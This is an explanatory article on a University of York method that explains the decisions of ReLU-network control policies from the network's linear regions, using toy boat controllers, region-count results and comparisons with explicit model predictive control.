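# Causal explanations of neural-network control policies from the geometry of ReLU networks

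## Learned controllers and the questions people ask about them

A control policy is the function an automatic controller uses to map the state it observes to an action, such as a rudder order or a change of speed. Engineers have long written these functions by hand, but for tasks too messy for that, they now often train a neural network instead. The network may steer well, yet the people responsible for it may be unable to tell why it made a particular turn. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) of the University of York propose a way to explain the decisions of ReLU networks, a common class of neural network. A ReLU network splits its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function on each. The method uses these regions to explain why the controller took one action and why it did not take another. It derives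 the explanations from the network's own weights rather than from a simplified copy of the network.

### From a state to an action

Policies of this kind usually come out of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. As Saulières (2025) sets out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the learner receives a state (a list of features such as position and speed), picks an action, arrives in a new state and collects a reward, which is just a number. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. One widespread method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each step, with reward r and new state s′, it corrects that estimate:

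Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and the one based on the latest step. α sets how far a single step moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards.

When there are only a few states, the estimates fit in a table. A boat or a robot has far too many states for that, so the Deep Q-Network, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs a number for each action, called the action score. The policy takes the action with the highest score. In a Deep Q-Network, the score is a forecast of reward. It has other meanings under other training methods, but this doesn't affect the geometry, because only the ranking of the scores determines the action.

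The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes its scores as

s(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the state, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Each entry of W₁x + b₁ belongs to one hidden neuron. A deeper network repeats the inner step several times before the final step.

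A toy case makes this concrete. Picture a boat that should keep to a straight line. Its state has two parts: x₁ is its distance from the line in tens of metres, positive to starboard (right), and x₂ is the angle between its bow and the line in tens of degrees, positive when the bow points to starboard. The controller can turn to port (left), hold course or turn to starboard. It has three hidden neurons:

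h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1)

h₃ = max(0, −x₂ − 2)

and three action scores:

port = 2h₁

hold = 1

starboard = 2h₂ + 2h₃

This network is untrained, and its weights are round numbers that keep the arithmetic short. If the boat is 20 metres to starboard of its line with its bow 10 degrees to starboard, then x = (2, 1). Neuron h₁ outputs 2, the other two neurons output 0, and the scores are 4 for port, 1 for hold and 0 for starboard. The boat therefore turns to port, back towards its line.

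Many networks pass the scores through one more function, the softmax, before choosing an action. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. The boat's scores of 4, 1 and 0 become about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Port still has the highest value, because the exponential grows with its argument and all the results share one divisor, so softmax never changes the order. If a controller always takes the top action, an explanation can therefore compare the raw scores and leave softmax out. A controller that drew its action at random, with the softmax outputs as probabilities, would hold course here about one time in twenty, and nothing about the state would explain when. Woods and colleagues allow an "arbitrary" function in this last position, which is too broad, since a function that reordered the scores could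 change the action.

Engineers call such controllers black boxes, which is slightly misleading because nothing about the boat controller is hidden. Still, if its owner asks why it turned to port, the answer "because twice h₁ was more than 1" is true, but few owners could use it. A patient person can work out what the arithmetic means for three neurons, but nobody can for several hundred. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that complex policies inside neural networks are hard to understand and that specific decisions are hard to justify. Access to the weights does not give people a reason they can follow. The York method still needs that access, so it cannot be used on a controller whose supplier keeps the network secret.

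### Explaining a decision and verifying a controller

Someone who sees a learned controller turn a boat to port may ask why it did that, or why it didn't hold its course. Answering either question means explaining one decision in one state. A safety engineer is more likely to ask whether there is any state in which the controller would do something dangerous. Answering that is called verification, and it has to cover every possible state.

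Suppose the owner requires that the boat never turn to starboard when it is already more than 30 metres to starboard of its line. Even a perfect explanation of the port turn at (2, 1) doesn't show whether the controller obeys this rule. The controller breaks it at x = (4, −3), where the boat is 40 metres to starboard with the bow 30 degrees to port. The scores there are 0 for port, 1 for hold and 2 for starboard, so the boat turns to starboard. A helmsman might defend that turn, since the boat is heading back to its line at a steep angle and needs to straighten up. But a verifier has to find that state before anyone can ask about it.

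Imrie and colleagues, also from York, describe a safety framework in which verification is one of six stages and an independent team plans it. Their example is a wheeled delivery vehicle that must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, and must not spend more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone. These requirements apply to whole journeys. They argue that "safe" is hard to define for a single pair of state and action, so even checking every state against a rule like the boat owner's would cover only part of what they want.

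Woods and colleagues also separate explanation from verification, but they reverse the two fields in the sentence that does so. Just before it, they list verifying that a system will not enter an unsafe state, whatever its input, among the goals of explainable reinforcement learning. Explaining one decision cannot verify that. Their better argument is that explanation stays useful after verification has succeeded, because users will not necessarily trust a system on a regulator's guarantee alone. That seems plausible, but aiming for trust is risky. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an explainer who wants trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with the one most likely to be true, which would be a fault in safety work.

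### What a "why" question asks for

Miller's paper reviews more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its most important finding for controllers is that people's why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the other thing unsaid. Miller borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for what the questioner expected or had in mind instead. Suppose Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who thought she would leave it closed, but not for someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since heat would be a reason to do either. A foil also reduces how much the explainer has to say. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs and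 leave out the wings and eyes.

Not everyone accepts that every why-question implies a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some questions are about a plain fact, typically when people are curious and not surprised. Ruben, whose objection appears in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could account for them if they were. This dispute matters little for a controller, since its users can ask both kinds of question. The choice of foil matters more, because "why port?" has two possible foils in the boat example, and the answers differ. The York method has the user specify the foil by naming the other action, the target action, in a why-not question.

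A foil is a different outcome, while a counterfactual is a change in the circumstances. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns that the literature often confuses the two. "Hold course" is a foil for the boat's turn to port. The state (0, 1), with the boat on its line and its bow at the same angle, is a counterfactual state in which the controller would hold. The distinction is clear with three actions but blurs with only two possible outcomes, because any change of outcome then leads to the one alternative.

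If people ask why when something surprises them, a good answer should correct whatever made it surprising. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) builds a theory on this idea. In their example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives off, or it may topple over. To an operator who does not know this, the movement seems pointless. The explanation makes a single correction to the operator's model of the robot by adding that the arm must be tucked before the robot moves. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation given only in terms of the system's own model a soliloquy. They define a minimally complete explanation as the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one in the person's model too.

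Woods and colleagues adopt both the idea of reconciliation and the phrase "minimally complete", but they use the phrase differently. They call a "why" explanation minimally complete when it contains no redundant constraint, that is, no inequality that the others already imply. Their algorithms take in a network, a state and, for a why-not question, a target action, but no information about the user. Two users with opposite misconceptions about the boat would therefore get the same answer, and one of them might learn nothing from it. It may be possible to tailor the explanations to the user, since according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), reconciliation does not depend on how the models are represented. However, someone would still have to find out what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the system already has this information,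 and they admit that in practice it would have to learn it.

### The York proposal

The work comes from the safety assurance of ships. Woods and colleagues name Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships as their example of a system with a learned policy in the abstract for the conference where they first presented the work. The UK Hydrographic Office and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), a partnership between the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York, funded them. The CfAA has also helped the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, develop a safety code for such ships, which the agency adopted in May 2026 (Kei, 2026, *MASS Momentum*). The code is not mandatory; *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (The News International, 2026) gives 2032 as the date for a binding framework. Kei also describes the industry shifting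 from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. People on board or ashore will therefore see a ship do something odd and want to know why.

Woods and colleagues claim that their answers are exact, meaning true of the network itself at every point the explanation covers, up to numerical tolerance. They say most earlier work explains a distilled policy, a simpler model that imitates the network. The imitation performs worse and may not reflect how the original works, so nobody can use it to guarantee the original's safety. Rules derived from the network's own regions avoid that problem in principle, because the network is linear inside each region.

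The record of the June 2025 conference in York lists the paper as refereed, and the text that Woods and two colleagues posted in May 2026 is essentially the same. It contains two algorithms, a discussion of their running time and a link to an implementation, but no experiment on a trained controller and no user study. Woods and colleagues describe their discussion as having "a purely theoretical basis" and ask for feedback from real users and regulators, for instance in the maritime sector.

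The method must therefore pass three tests, and passing one doesn't help with the others. Its answer must be true of the network, which anyone can check for the boat by computing the scores at other states that the answer covers. The answer must also identify a cause. If it mentions the boat's heading, it matters whether a different heading would have changed the action, and whether the heading could have been different while the boat stayed where it was.

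Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning do not test whether people can use the explanations. Saulières counted 238 papers squarely about the subject, of which 55 included a user study. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained programs to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, then asked 100 people to identify a program's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would give 25% correct. A method that showed video of the program in similar situations reached 53.0%, while the two methods that explained only the next action scored 28.7% and 22.5%. This was not a fair test of answers like the York ones, since a single action may reveal little about a goal. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right, so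 a regulator who asked ships' officers whether an explanation made sense to them would not learn whether they could use it.

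## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions

For any given state, each hidden neuron of a ReLU network is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. The first neuron of the boat's steering controller, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), is on when x₁ + x₂ is more than 1 and off otherwise. On a chart of x₁ against x₂, the states where x₁ + x₂ equals 1 form a straight line. The neuron is on for every state on one side of the line and off for every state on the other. Each side is called a half-space. With three inputs the dividing line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane.

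### From on/off tests to a linear function

Write 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, and each state gets a list of bits, its activation pattern. At the steering controller's state (2, 1) only h₁ is on, so the pattern is 100. Any other state with this pattern must give the same three test results, which means that it satisfies three inequalities:

x₁ + x₂ > 1

x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1

x₂ ≥ −2

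The inputs that share an activation pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex polyhedron. This is a flat-sided shape that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and it may extend forever in some directions. Each such polyhedron is a linear region.

Inside a linear region the network's formula no longer needs the max, because the ReLU step amounts to multiplying each neuron's weighted sum by its bit. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the bits of the pattern down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula for one hidden layer becomes

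s(x) = W₂ D (W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂ D W₁) x + (W₂ D b₁ + b₂)

This is a matrix times the state plus a constant, so it is a linear function (strictly, an affine one). The York method's claim to exactness depends on this step, which involves no approximation. The scores also don't jump at the edge of a region. The neuron that switches there has a weighted sum of exactly zero, so it contributes nothing whether its bit is 1 or 0, and the functions on the two sides agree at the edge.

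### The boat example

The steering controller is an unusual case. Its lines for h₁ and h₂ are parallel, so those two neurons can never be on together, and training almost never produces exactly parallel lines. A second controller on the same boat, which sets its speed, is more typical and is the boat example from here on. Its inputs are the closing speed x₁, meaning how fast the boat is approaching whatever lies ahead, in metres per second, and the wave height x₂ in metres. Both run from 0 to 4. The three hidden neurons are

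h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 1)

h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4)

and the three action scores are

KEEP = 1

SLOW = h₁ + h₂

STOP = 3h₃

KEEP holds the present speed. The weights are again untrained round numbers. At a closing speed of 3 in waves of 1.5 metres, the neurons output 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The scores are 1 for KEEP, 2.5 for SLOW and 1.5 for STOP, so the boat slows down.

Three bits allow eight patterns, and the matrix formula gives the scores for each. In pattern 110, h₁ and h₂ are on and h₃ is off. Multiplying by D sets h₃ to 0, and the row for SLOW adds h₁ and h₂, so SLOW = (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) = x₁ + x₂ − 2. The score for STOP is 0. The table gives the scores for all eight patterns, omitting KEEP, whose score is always 1.

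| Pattern | States in the region | SLOW | STOP | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 | KEEP |
| 100 | x₁ > 1, x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | x₁ − 1 | 0 | KEEP if x₁ < 2, SLOW if x₁ > 2 |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ > 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | x₂ − 1 | 0 | KEEP if x₂ < 2, SLOW if x₂ > 2 |
| 110 | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | 0 | KEEP if x₁ + x₂ < 3, SLOW if more |
| 101 | x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ > 4 | x₁ − 1 | 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 12 | SLOW |
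| 011 | x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ > 4 | x₂ − 1 | 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 12 | SLOW |
| 111 | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1, x₁ + x₂ > 4 | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 12 | SLOW if x₁ + x₂ < 5, STOP if more |
| 001 | none | | | |

No input produces the pattern 001, because x₁ and x₂ would each have to be at most 1 and add up to more than 4. The other seven patterns all occur. Where two scores are equal, for instance at x₁ = 2 in calm water, a fixed rule has to determine the action.

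The map of actions is simpler than the map of regions. The boat keeps its speed when x₁ and x₂ are both below 2 and their sum is below 3. It stops when the sum is above 5, and it slows down everywhere else. KEEP covers 22% of the square's area, SLOW 50% and STOP 28%.

Four of the seven regions contain two actions, so the activation pattern alone often doesn't determine what the boat will do. SLOW occurs in six regions, and the SLOW states don't form a convex set. The boat slows at (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5) but keeps its speed at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25). A single list of linear inequalities always describes a convex set, so an explanation in that form can cover only some of the SLOW states.

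The limits on the inputs matter too. In region 101, STOP beats SLOW when 2x₁ + 3x₂ is more than 11. This never happens inside the square, where the region's highest sum is 11, at the corner (4, 1). At a closing speed of 5 in one-metre waves, which is outside the square, the pattern would still be 101, but the boat would stop.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of states with one activation pattern an "activation region". They use "linear region" for the set formed by merging neighbouring activation regions that share a function. For example, if the 3 in STOP = 3h₃ were 0, the line for h₃ would still separate activation patterns, but every score would have the same formula on both sides. The merged sets need not be convex. The paper shows that for almost all weights the numbers of activation regions and linear regions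 are very similar. Much of the literature ignores the difference.

### Why boundaries bend in deeper layers

A second-layer neuron takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs, and those outputs are different functions of the state in different regions. Suppose the boat's network also had a second-layer neuron g = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). In region 100, where only h₁ is on, g is on when x₁ is more than 2. In region 010 it is on when x₂ is more than 2, and in region 110 when x₁ + x₂ is more than 3. In region 000, h₁ + h₂ − 1 equals −1, so g is never on. The boundary of g runs vertically from (2, 0) to (2, 1), diagonally to (1, 2), and then horizontally to (0, 2). It is straight inside each first-layer region and bends where it crosses a first-layer line. It cuts three of the seven regions in two, which makes ten regions in total.

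This line is also the border between KEEP and SLOW, because SLOW minus KEEP is h₁ + h₂ − 1. The border between any two actions behaves like the boundary of an extra neuron after the last hidden layer, and it bends for the same reason.

Liu, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology*, write this out for any number of layers. In slightly changed notation, let Dⱼ be the diagonal matrix of the bits in layer j. Start with A₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁, then continue with

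Aⱼ = Wⱼ Dⱼ₋₁ Aⱼ₋₁

cⱼ = Wⱼ Dⱼ₋₁ cⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ

Neuron k of layer j is on when the k-th entry of Aⱼx + cⱼ is positive. Each inequality is linear in the state, but its coefficients depend on the bits of every earlier layer, so it applies only to states that share those bits. After the last hidden layer L, the scores are W_{L+1} D_L (A_L x + c_L) + b_{L+1}. Finding the inequalities for a given state takes little computation, because running the network once gives every bit, from which the products and one inequality per hidden neuron follow. Woods and colleagues print the inequalities with each layer's own weights, in the form wx ≤ −b. If x is the state, that form is correct only for the first layer, so anyone who reimplements the method needs the products above for later layers.

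A bent boundary can form a closed loop. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first three neurons make seven regions, as in the boat example. The fourth neuron's boundary is a ring of six segments that cuts six of those regions in two, which brings the total to 13. In other networks, a single neuron's boundary can consist of separate pieces.

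### How many regions there are

A network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns, so it can have at most 2ⁿ regions. This limit is 8 for the boat, about a million for 20 neurons and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. The boat has only seven regions, even though each of its three lines crosses the other two, so Woods and colleagues are wrong to describe the limit as the case in which all the neurons' hyperplanes intersect.

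The number of inputs is what limits the count. Draw the boat's lines one at a time. The first splits the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first and splits both, which makes four. The third crosses two lines, so they cut it into three pieces, and each piece splits one region, which makes seven. In general, n hyperplanes in a space with d inputs make

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This assumes that none are parallel and no more than d meet at one point. The sum reaches 2ⁿ only when there are no more neurons than inputs. For one hidden layer of 64 neurons it gives 2,081 regions with two inputs, 679,121 with four and about 5.1 billion with eight.

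Extra layers could in principle add far more regions, because bent boundaries can cross each other repeatedly. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, according to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024). Real networks have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random weights the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (Tn)ᵈ/d!, where T is a constant that depends on the typical size of the weights and biases but not directly on the depth. They argue that a network can have a great many patterns only if a typical neuron switches on and off many times as the state changes. Its weighted sum would have to cross zero repeatedly, which requires very large or very well coordinated weights. Such weights are unlikely at the start of training and hard to learn.

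The theorem is about averages, and T could grow during training, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained controller. Their experiments suggest that it still roughly holds for trained networks. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted regions on flat slices through the input space. The counts started near n²/2, as expected for a two-dimensional slice, then fell slightly and recovered. The counts stayed in that range even when the networks had to memorise random data.

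Other published counts agree with this. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, found 166 regions in a random network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons would have 211. Gaines and Bi trained small networks to sort points into clusters and then listed every region. Their networks with 64 neurons in four layers had on average about 624,000 regions for four inputs and 5.0 million for five, compared with 679,121 and 8.3 million for a single layer of the same size. Stacking the neurons in layers therefore did not give these networks more regions.

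For a single layer with 16 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 6,885 regions, while the experimental runs averaged 6,884.87. A few runs seem to have missed a region, presumably through rounding, which shows what "up to numerical tolerance" means in practice.

Even these reduced numbers are large. For networks with a few hundred neurons, Vincent and Schwager report 100,000 to a million regions in a chosen part of the input space, and they know of no accurate way to estimate the number without listing the regions. Gaines and Bi stopped at 8 million regions, with the list still incomplete, for two networks with 128 neurons and eight or ten inputs. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, list regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, but going from four inputs to eight multiplies the number of regions for a layer of 64 neurons by about 7,500.

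The networks in *Hyperlyve* are Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles to a resting point, rather than policies. One of them, with two inputs and eight neurons, makes 16 regions, while the formula gives a maximum of 37. Eight lines through a single point would also make 16 regions, and Yarbrough and colleagues note that many boundaries in such functions do meet at the resting point. A general formula can therefore be far from the actual count for a network with a specialized purpose.

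### Regions along a controller's path

A controller in use visits only some of its regions. The main study of this for trained policies is *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues. They trained simulated robots to run, walk and swim, using 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 neurons, and repeated each training run five times. They then joined the successive states of a trajectory with straight lines and calculated exactly where each line crossed from one region to another.

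Training only moderately concentrated small regions in the places the robot visits most. Along the path of the finished policy, the number of crossings between regions rose by about 50% from the start of training to the end. The researchers had expected a stronger effect, since small regions allow finer control. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, with a small extra increase for deeper networks. A robot taking random actions crossed between regions at a similar rate.

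The density of crossings fell along the paths the robot took at each stage of training, because the paths grew longer as the robot learned to move. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* reports only this decrease in summarising the study, which gives the wrong impression of the finished policy's own path.

This is mildly encouraging for explanations, because a trained controller doesn't seem to divide the states it usually visits into tiny regions, each with its own explanation. The evidence is narrow, since most of the tasks were repetitive gaits, although a simulated moon landing gave similar results. Networks trained to copy an expert didn't show the general rise in density, so the training method may matter. The region counts from 2026 come from classifiers and Lyapunov functions, so they don't settle the question.

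### Neighbouring regions and the distance between them

Two regions are neighbours if they share a facet, and their patterns then differ in exactly one bit. In the boat example, region 000 has two neighbours, 100 and 010, but none across the line for h₃, because 001 is empty. Region 110 has three neighbours. The average over all seven regions is 18/7, or about 2.6 neighbours per region.

Gaines and Bi prove that this average is at most twice the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is, so the boat's limit is 4. The theorem holds for fully connected ReLU networks with almost any weights, excluding coincidences such as parallel lines. They also prove that the average approaches the limit as the layer grows in networks with one hidden layer, and in their experiments the averages for deep networks approached it too. Networks with 64 neurons in four layers averaged 7.85 neighbours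 for four inputs and 9.80 for five, against limits of 8 and 10. Each region also has at least as many neighbours as the network has inputs or first-layer neurons, whichever is fewer.

Each facet has a region on either side, so the average number of facets per region is twice the number of facets divided by the number of regions. The proof then removes one neuron from the last layer. Each piece of that neuron's boundary had cut one region in two, so the number of regions falls by exactly the number of pieces. The boundary is itself divided into regions, in a space with one fewer dimension, so the proof can use induction on both the number of neurons and the number of inputs. The result for straight hyperplanes dates from 1991. Gaines and Bi extended it to bent hyperplanes by counting with activation patterns.

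Describing a region takes one inequality for each of its facets, once the redundant inequalities are removed. In a controller with two inputs and several hundred neurons, each region starts with several hundred inequalities, but on average no more than four are needed. With 50 inputs, the limit on this average would be 100, which is far too many for a person to read.

The regions that matter may also have more neighbours than average. In networks trained on house prices, photographs and handwritten digits, Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data tended to have more neighbours than the theorem's limit on the average. They can't yet fully explain why. If the same is true of control policies, the states that usually occur when a controller is running will need longer descriptions than the theorem suggests.

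The distance between two regions is the smallest number of facets a path must cross to get from one to the other. If the widest of ℓ hidden layers has m neurons, this distance is at most (m + 1)^ℓ, regardless of the number of inputs. This is because a straight line between the regions crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so these hyperplanes divide it into at most m + 1 segments. Within each segment the second-layer boundaries are flat, so the line crosses each of those at most once too, and the same argument applies to later layers. In the boat example, the distance between any two regions is at most three.

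For deep networks this bound is loose. For four layers of 16 neurons it is 17⁴ = 83,521, while Gaines and Bi estimate the real figure at 71 to 76. Their estimates are probably somewhat too high. In a network with one hidden layer, the largest distance is exactly the number of neurons, since two states very far out in opposite directions differ in every bit and the straight line between them crosses each hyperplane once. Their figures for four inputs and 4, 8 and 16 neurons are higher, at 5.5, 10.6 and 22.5, because each is the midpoint between an upper and a lower estimate.

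Counting the bits in which two activation patterns differ is faster than finding the shortest route between their regions, but in a deep network it can underestimate the number of boundary crossings on that route. The route may have to cross the same bent boundary more than once, and each pair of crossings returns the bit to its earlier value, so the bit count does not include them.

### A relative in control engineering

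Control engineers already had controllers of this form before neural networks became popular. In model predictive control, a computer uses a model of the system to plan the next several actions, choosing those that minimise an objective function within limits such as a maximum speed. It carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Solving this optimisation problem at every step can be too slow for a small onboard computer, so explicit model predictive control solves it in advance for all states.

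Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020) compare ReLU networks with explicit model predictive control (MPC) in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*. If the model in MPC is linear, the constraints are linear inequalities and the cost is linear or quadratic, then the best action is a piecewise affine function of the state. Like a ReLU network, this function has convex regions and is affine on each one. The number of regions can also become a problem, because in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of constraints and the onboard computer has to store every region.

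In theory, the translation works in both directions. A ReLU network can exactly reproduce any convex function made of N affine pieces, using N layers that each have one more neuron than the network has inputs. Conversely, every continuous piecewise affine function is a linear function of the solution to some optimisation problem of this type. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka concede that the second construction is very hard, perhaps impossible, to carry out as an algorithm. Research on the link continues, for example in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026).

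The two kinds of region are alike mathematically but not in what they mean. In explicit model predictive control, a region normally corresponds to a particular set of limits that the plan has reached, so an engineer can describe it as "the engine is at full power and the speed limit isn't binding". The boat's pattern 110 has no such description, because it records only which weighted sums are positive, and nobody chose those sums to stand for anything. An explicit predictive controller usually outputs a quantity, such as a rudder angle, that varies smoothly within a region. The boat's scores vary in the same way, but its action changes only when another score overtakes the highest one.

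### Which networks the picture covers

Woods and colleagues restrict their method to fully connected layers with ReLU between them. The geometry itself covers more. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, list regions for networks with several other common parts:

- Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number such as 0.01 where ReLU replaces them with zero. The half-spaces stay the same, and D contains 1 and 0.01 in place of 1 and 0.
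- A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It is a linear step, so one large matrix, mostly zeros, can represent it.
- A residual or skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to a later one, and a sum of linear functions is linear.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network. Once training is over the scaling is fixed, and the step is affine.

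Wei and colleagues also include pooling, which condenses a group of neighbouring values into one. Max-pooling keeps the largest. Comparing two values gives a linear inequality as long as both are linear in the state, so regions still exist, but the pattern now has to record which value was largest and no longer consists only of ones and zeros. Maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, work the same way. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) lists them with ReLU and leaky ReLU among the operations for which regions can be counted.

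Gaines and Bi proved their results about neighbouring regions only for fully connected ReLU networks, and they say they cannot yet describe the effect of convolutions or skip connections. Scale is also an obstacle for controllers that work from camera images. Liu and colleagues call all the methods for listing regions "woefully inadequate" for today's large networks, some of which have more than 100,000 inputs. Finding the region that contains a given image is still feasible, but the inequalities that define it would involve the brightness of thousands of pixels, which would tell an operator very little.

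A network with a smooth activation function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which is common in control policies, is not exactly linear on any region, because the function curves everywhere. Attention layers in transformers also prevent exact linearity because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and layer normalisation does so because it divides by a number computed from the current input. Exact explanations for such a controller would require replacing it with a piecewise linear one, and they would then be exact for the replacement but not necessarily for the original.

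## Answering "why this action?"

When the boat closes on something at 0.9 metres per second in waves of 0.9 metres, it keeps its speed. In the York method, the answer to "why?" is a list of inequalities on the state: the closing speed x₁ is at most 1, and the wave height x₂ is at most 1. This means that the boat keeps its speed in every state that meets both conditions. Computing the answer takes one run of the network and a series of small optimisation problems.

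### From a state to a list of inequalities

Woods and colleagues start by running the network on the state and noting which hidden neurons are on. At (0.9, 0.9) the three weighted sums are −0.1, −0.1 and −2.2, so the pattern is 000. Each neuron contributes one inequality:

x₁ ≤ 1

x₂ ≤ 1

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4

The next step adds one inequality for each rival action, requiring the chosen action to have the higher score. In this region the scores are constant, at 1 for KEEP and 0 for the other two, so both inequalities reduce to 1 > 0, which is always true, and the program can drop them. The published algorithm compares the scores after softmax, which would generally make the inequalities nonlinear. Comparing the raw scores avoids this problem, and *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) does so in a similar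 calculation.

Some of the remaining inequalities may be redundant. To test one, the program removes it and computes the largest value its left side can take while the others still hold. If that value is within the limit, the others imply the inequality, so the program drops it. Maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities is called linear programming, and standard software does it quickly.

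Since x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1, their sum is at most 2, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 is redundant. Testing x₁ ≤ 1 means maximizing x₁ subject to x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. The printed algorithm has no limits on the inputs, so x₁ can grow indefinitely as x₂ becomes more negative. Wave heights can't be negative, and adding that constraint lowers the maximum to 4. In both cases x₁ can exceed 1, so the inequality stays, as does x₂ ≤ 1 for the same reason.

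The winning inequalities contribute more to the answer at (1.5, 0.5), where the boat also keeps its speed. The pattern there is 100, which gives x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, and KEEP beats SLOW when x₁ < 2. The limit on the sum is again redundant, so the answer is 1 ≤ x₁ < 2 and x₂ ≤ 1. The lower limit on x₁ is included only because h₁ switches on at x₁ = 1. It doesn't affect the decision, since the boat also keeps its speed when x₁ is below 1.

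Much of this procedure is older than the York paper. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) used the coefficients of the region's linear function to show which inputs favoured a class, and the non-redundant boundaries to show why the input was in that region. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) also works with the region's linear function and reproduces individual predictions without error. Woods and colleagues add a step that turns the comparison of scores into inequalities and lists them with the boundaries. This matters in regions that contain more than one action, such as region 100.

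### What the answer costs

Woods and colleagues say that finding the region takes O(1) time, which is fixed whatever the size of the network, and that the whole answer takes O(n) time, proportional to the number n of neurons. Both figures are wrong for the algorithm they print, because running the network and working out the inequalities both take longer the more weights the network has. By the formulas of Chu and colleagues, a controller with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and three actions needs 4,352 multiplications to find the pattern and 21,440 more for the coefficients, which is still very little computation.

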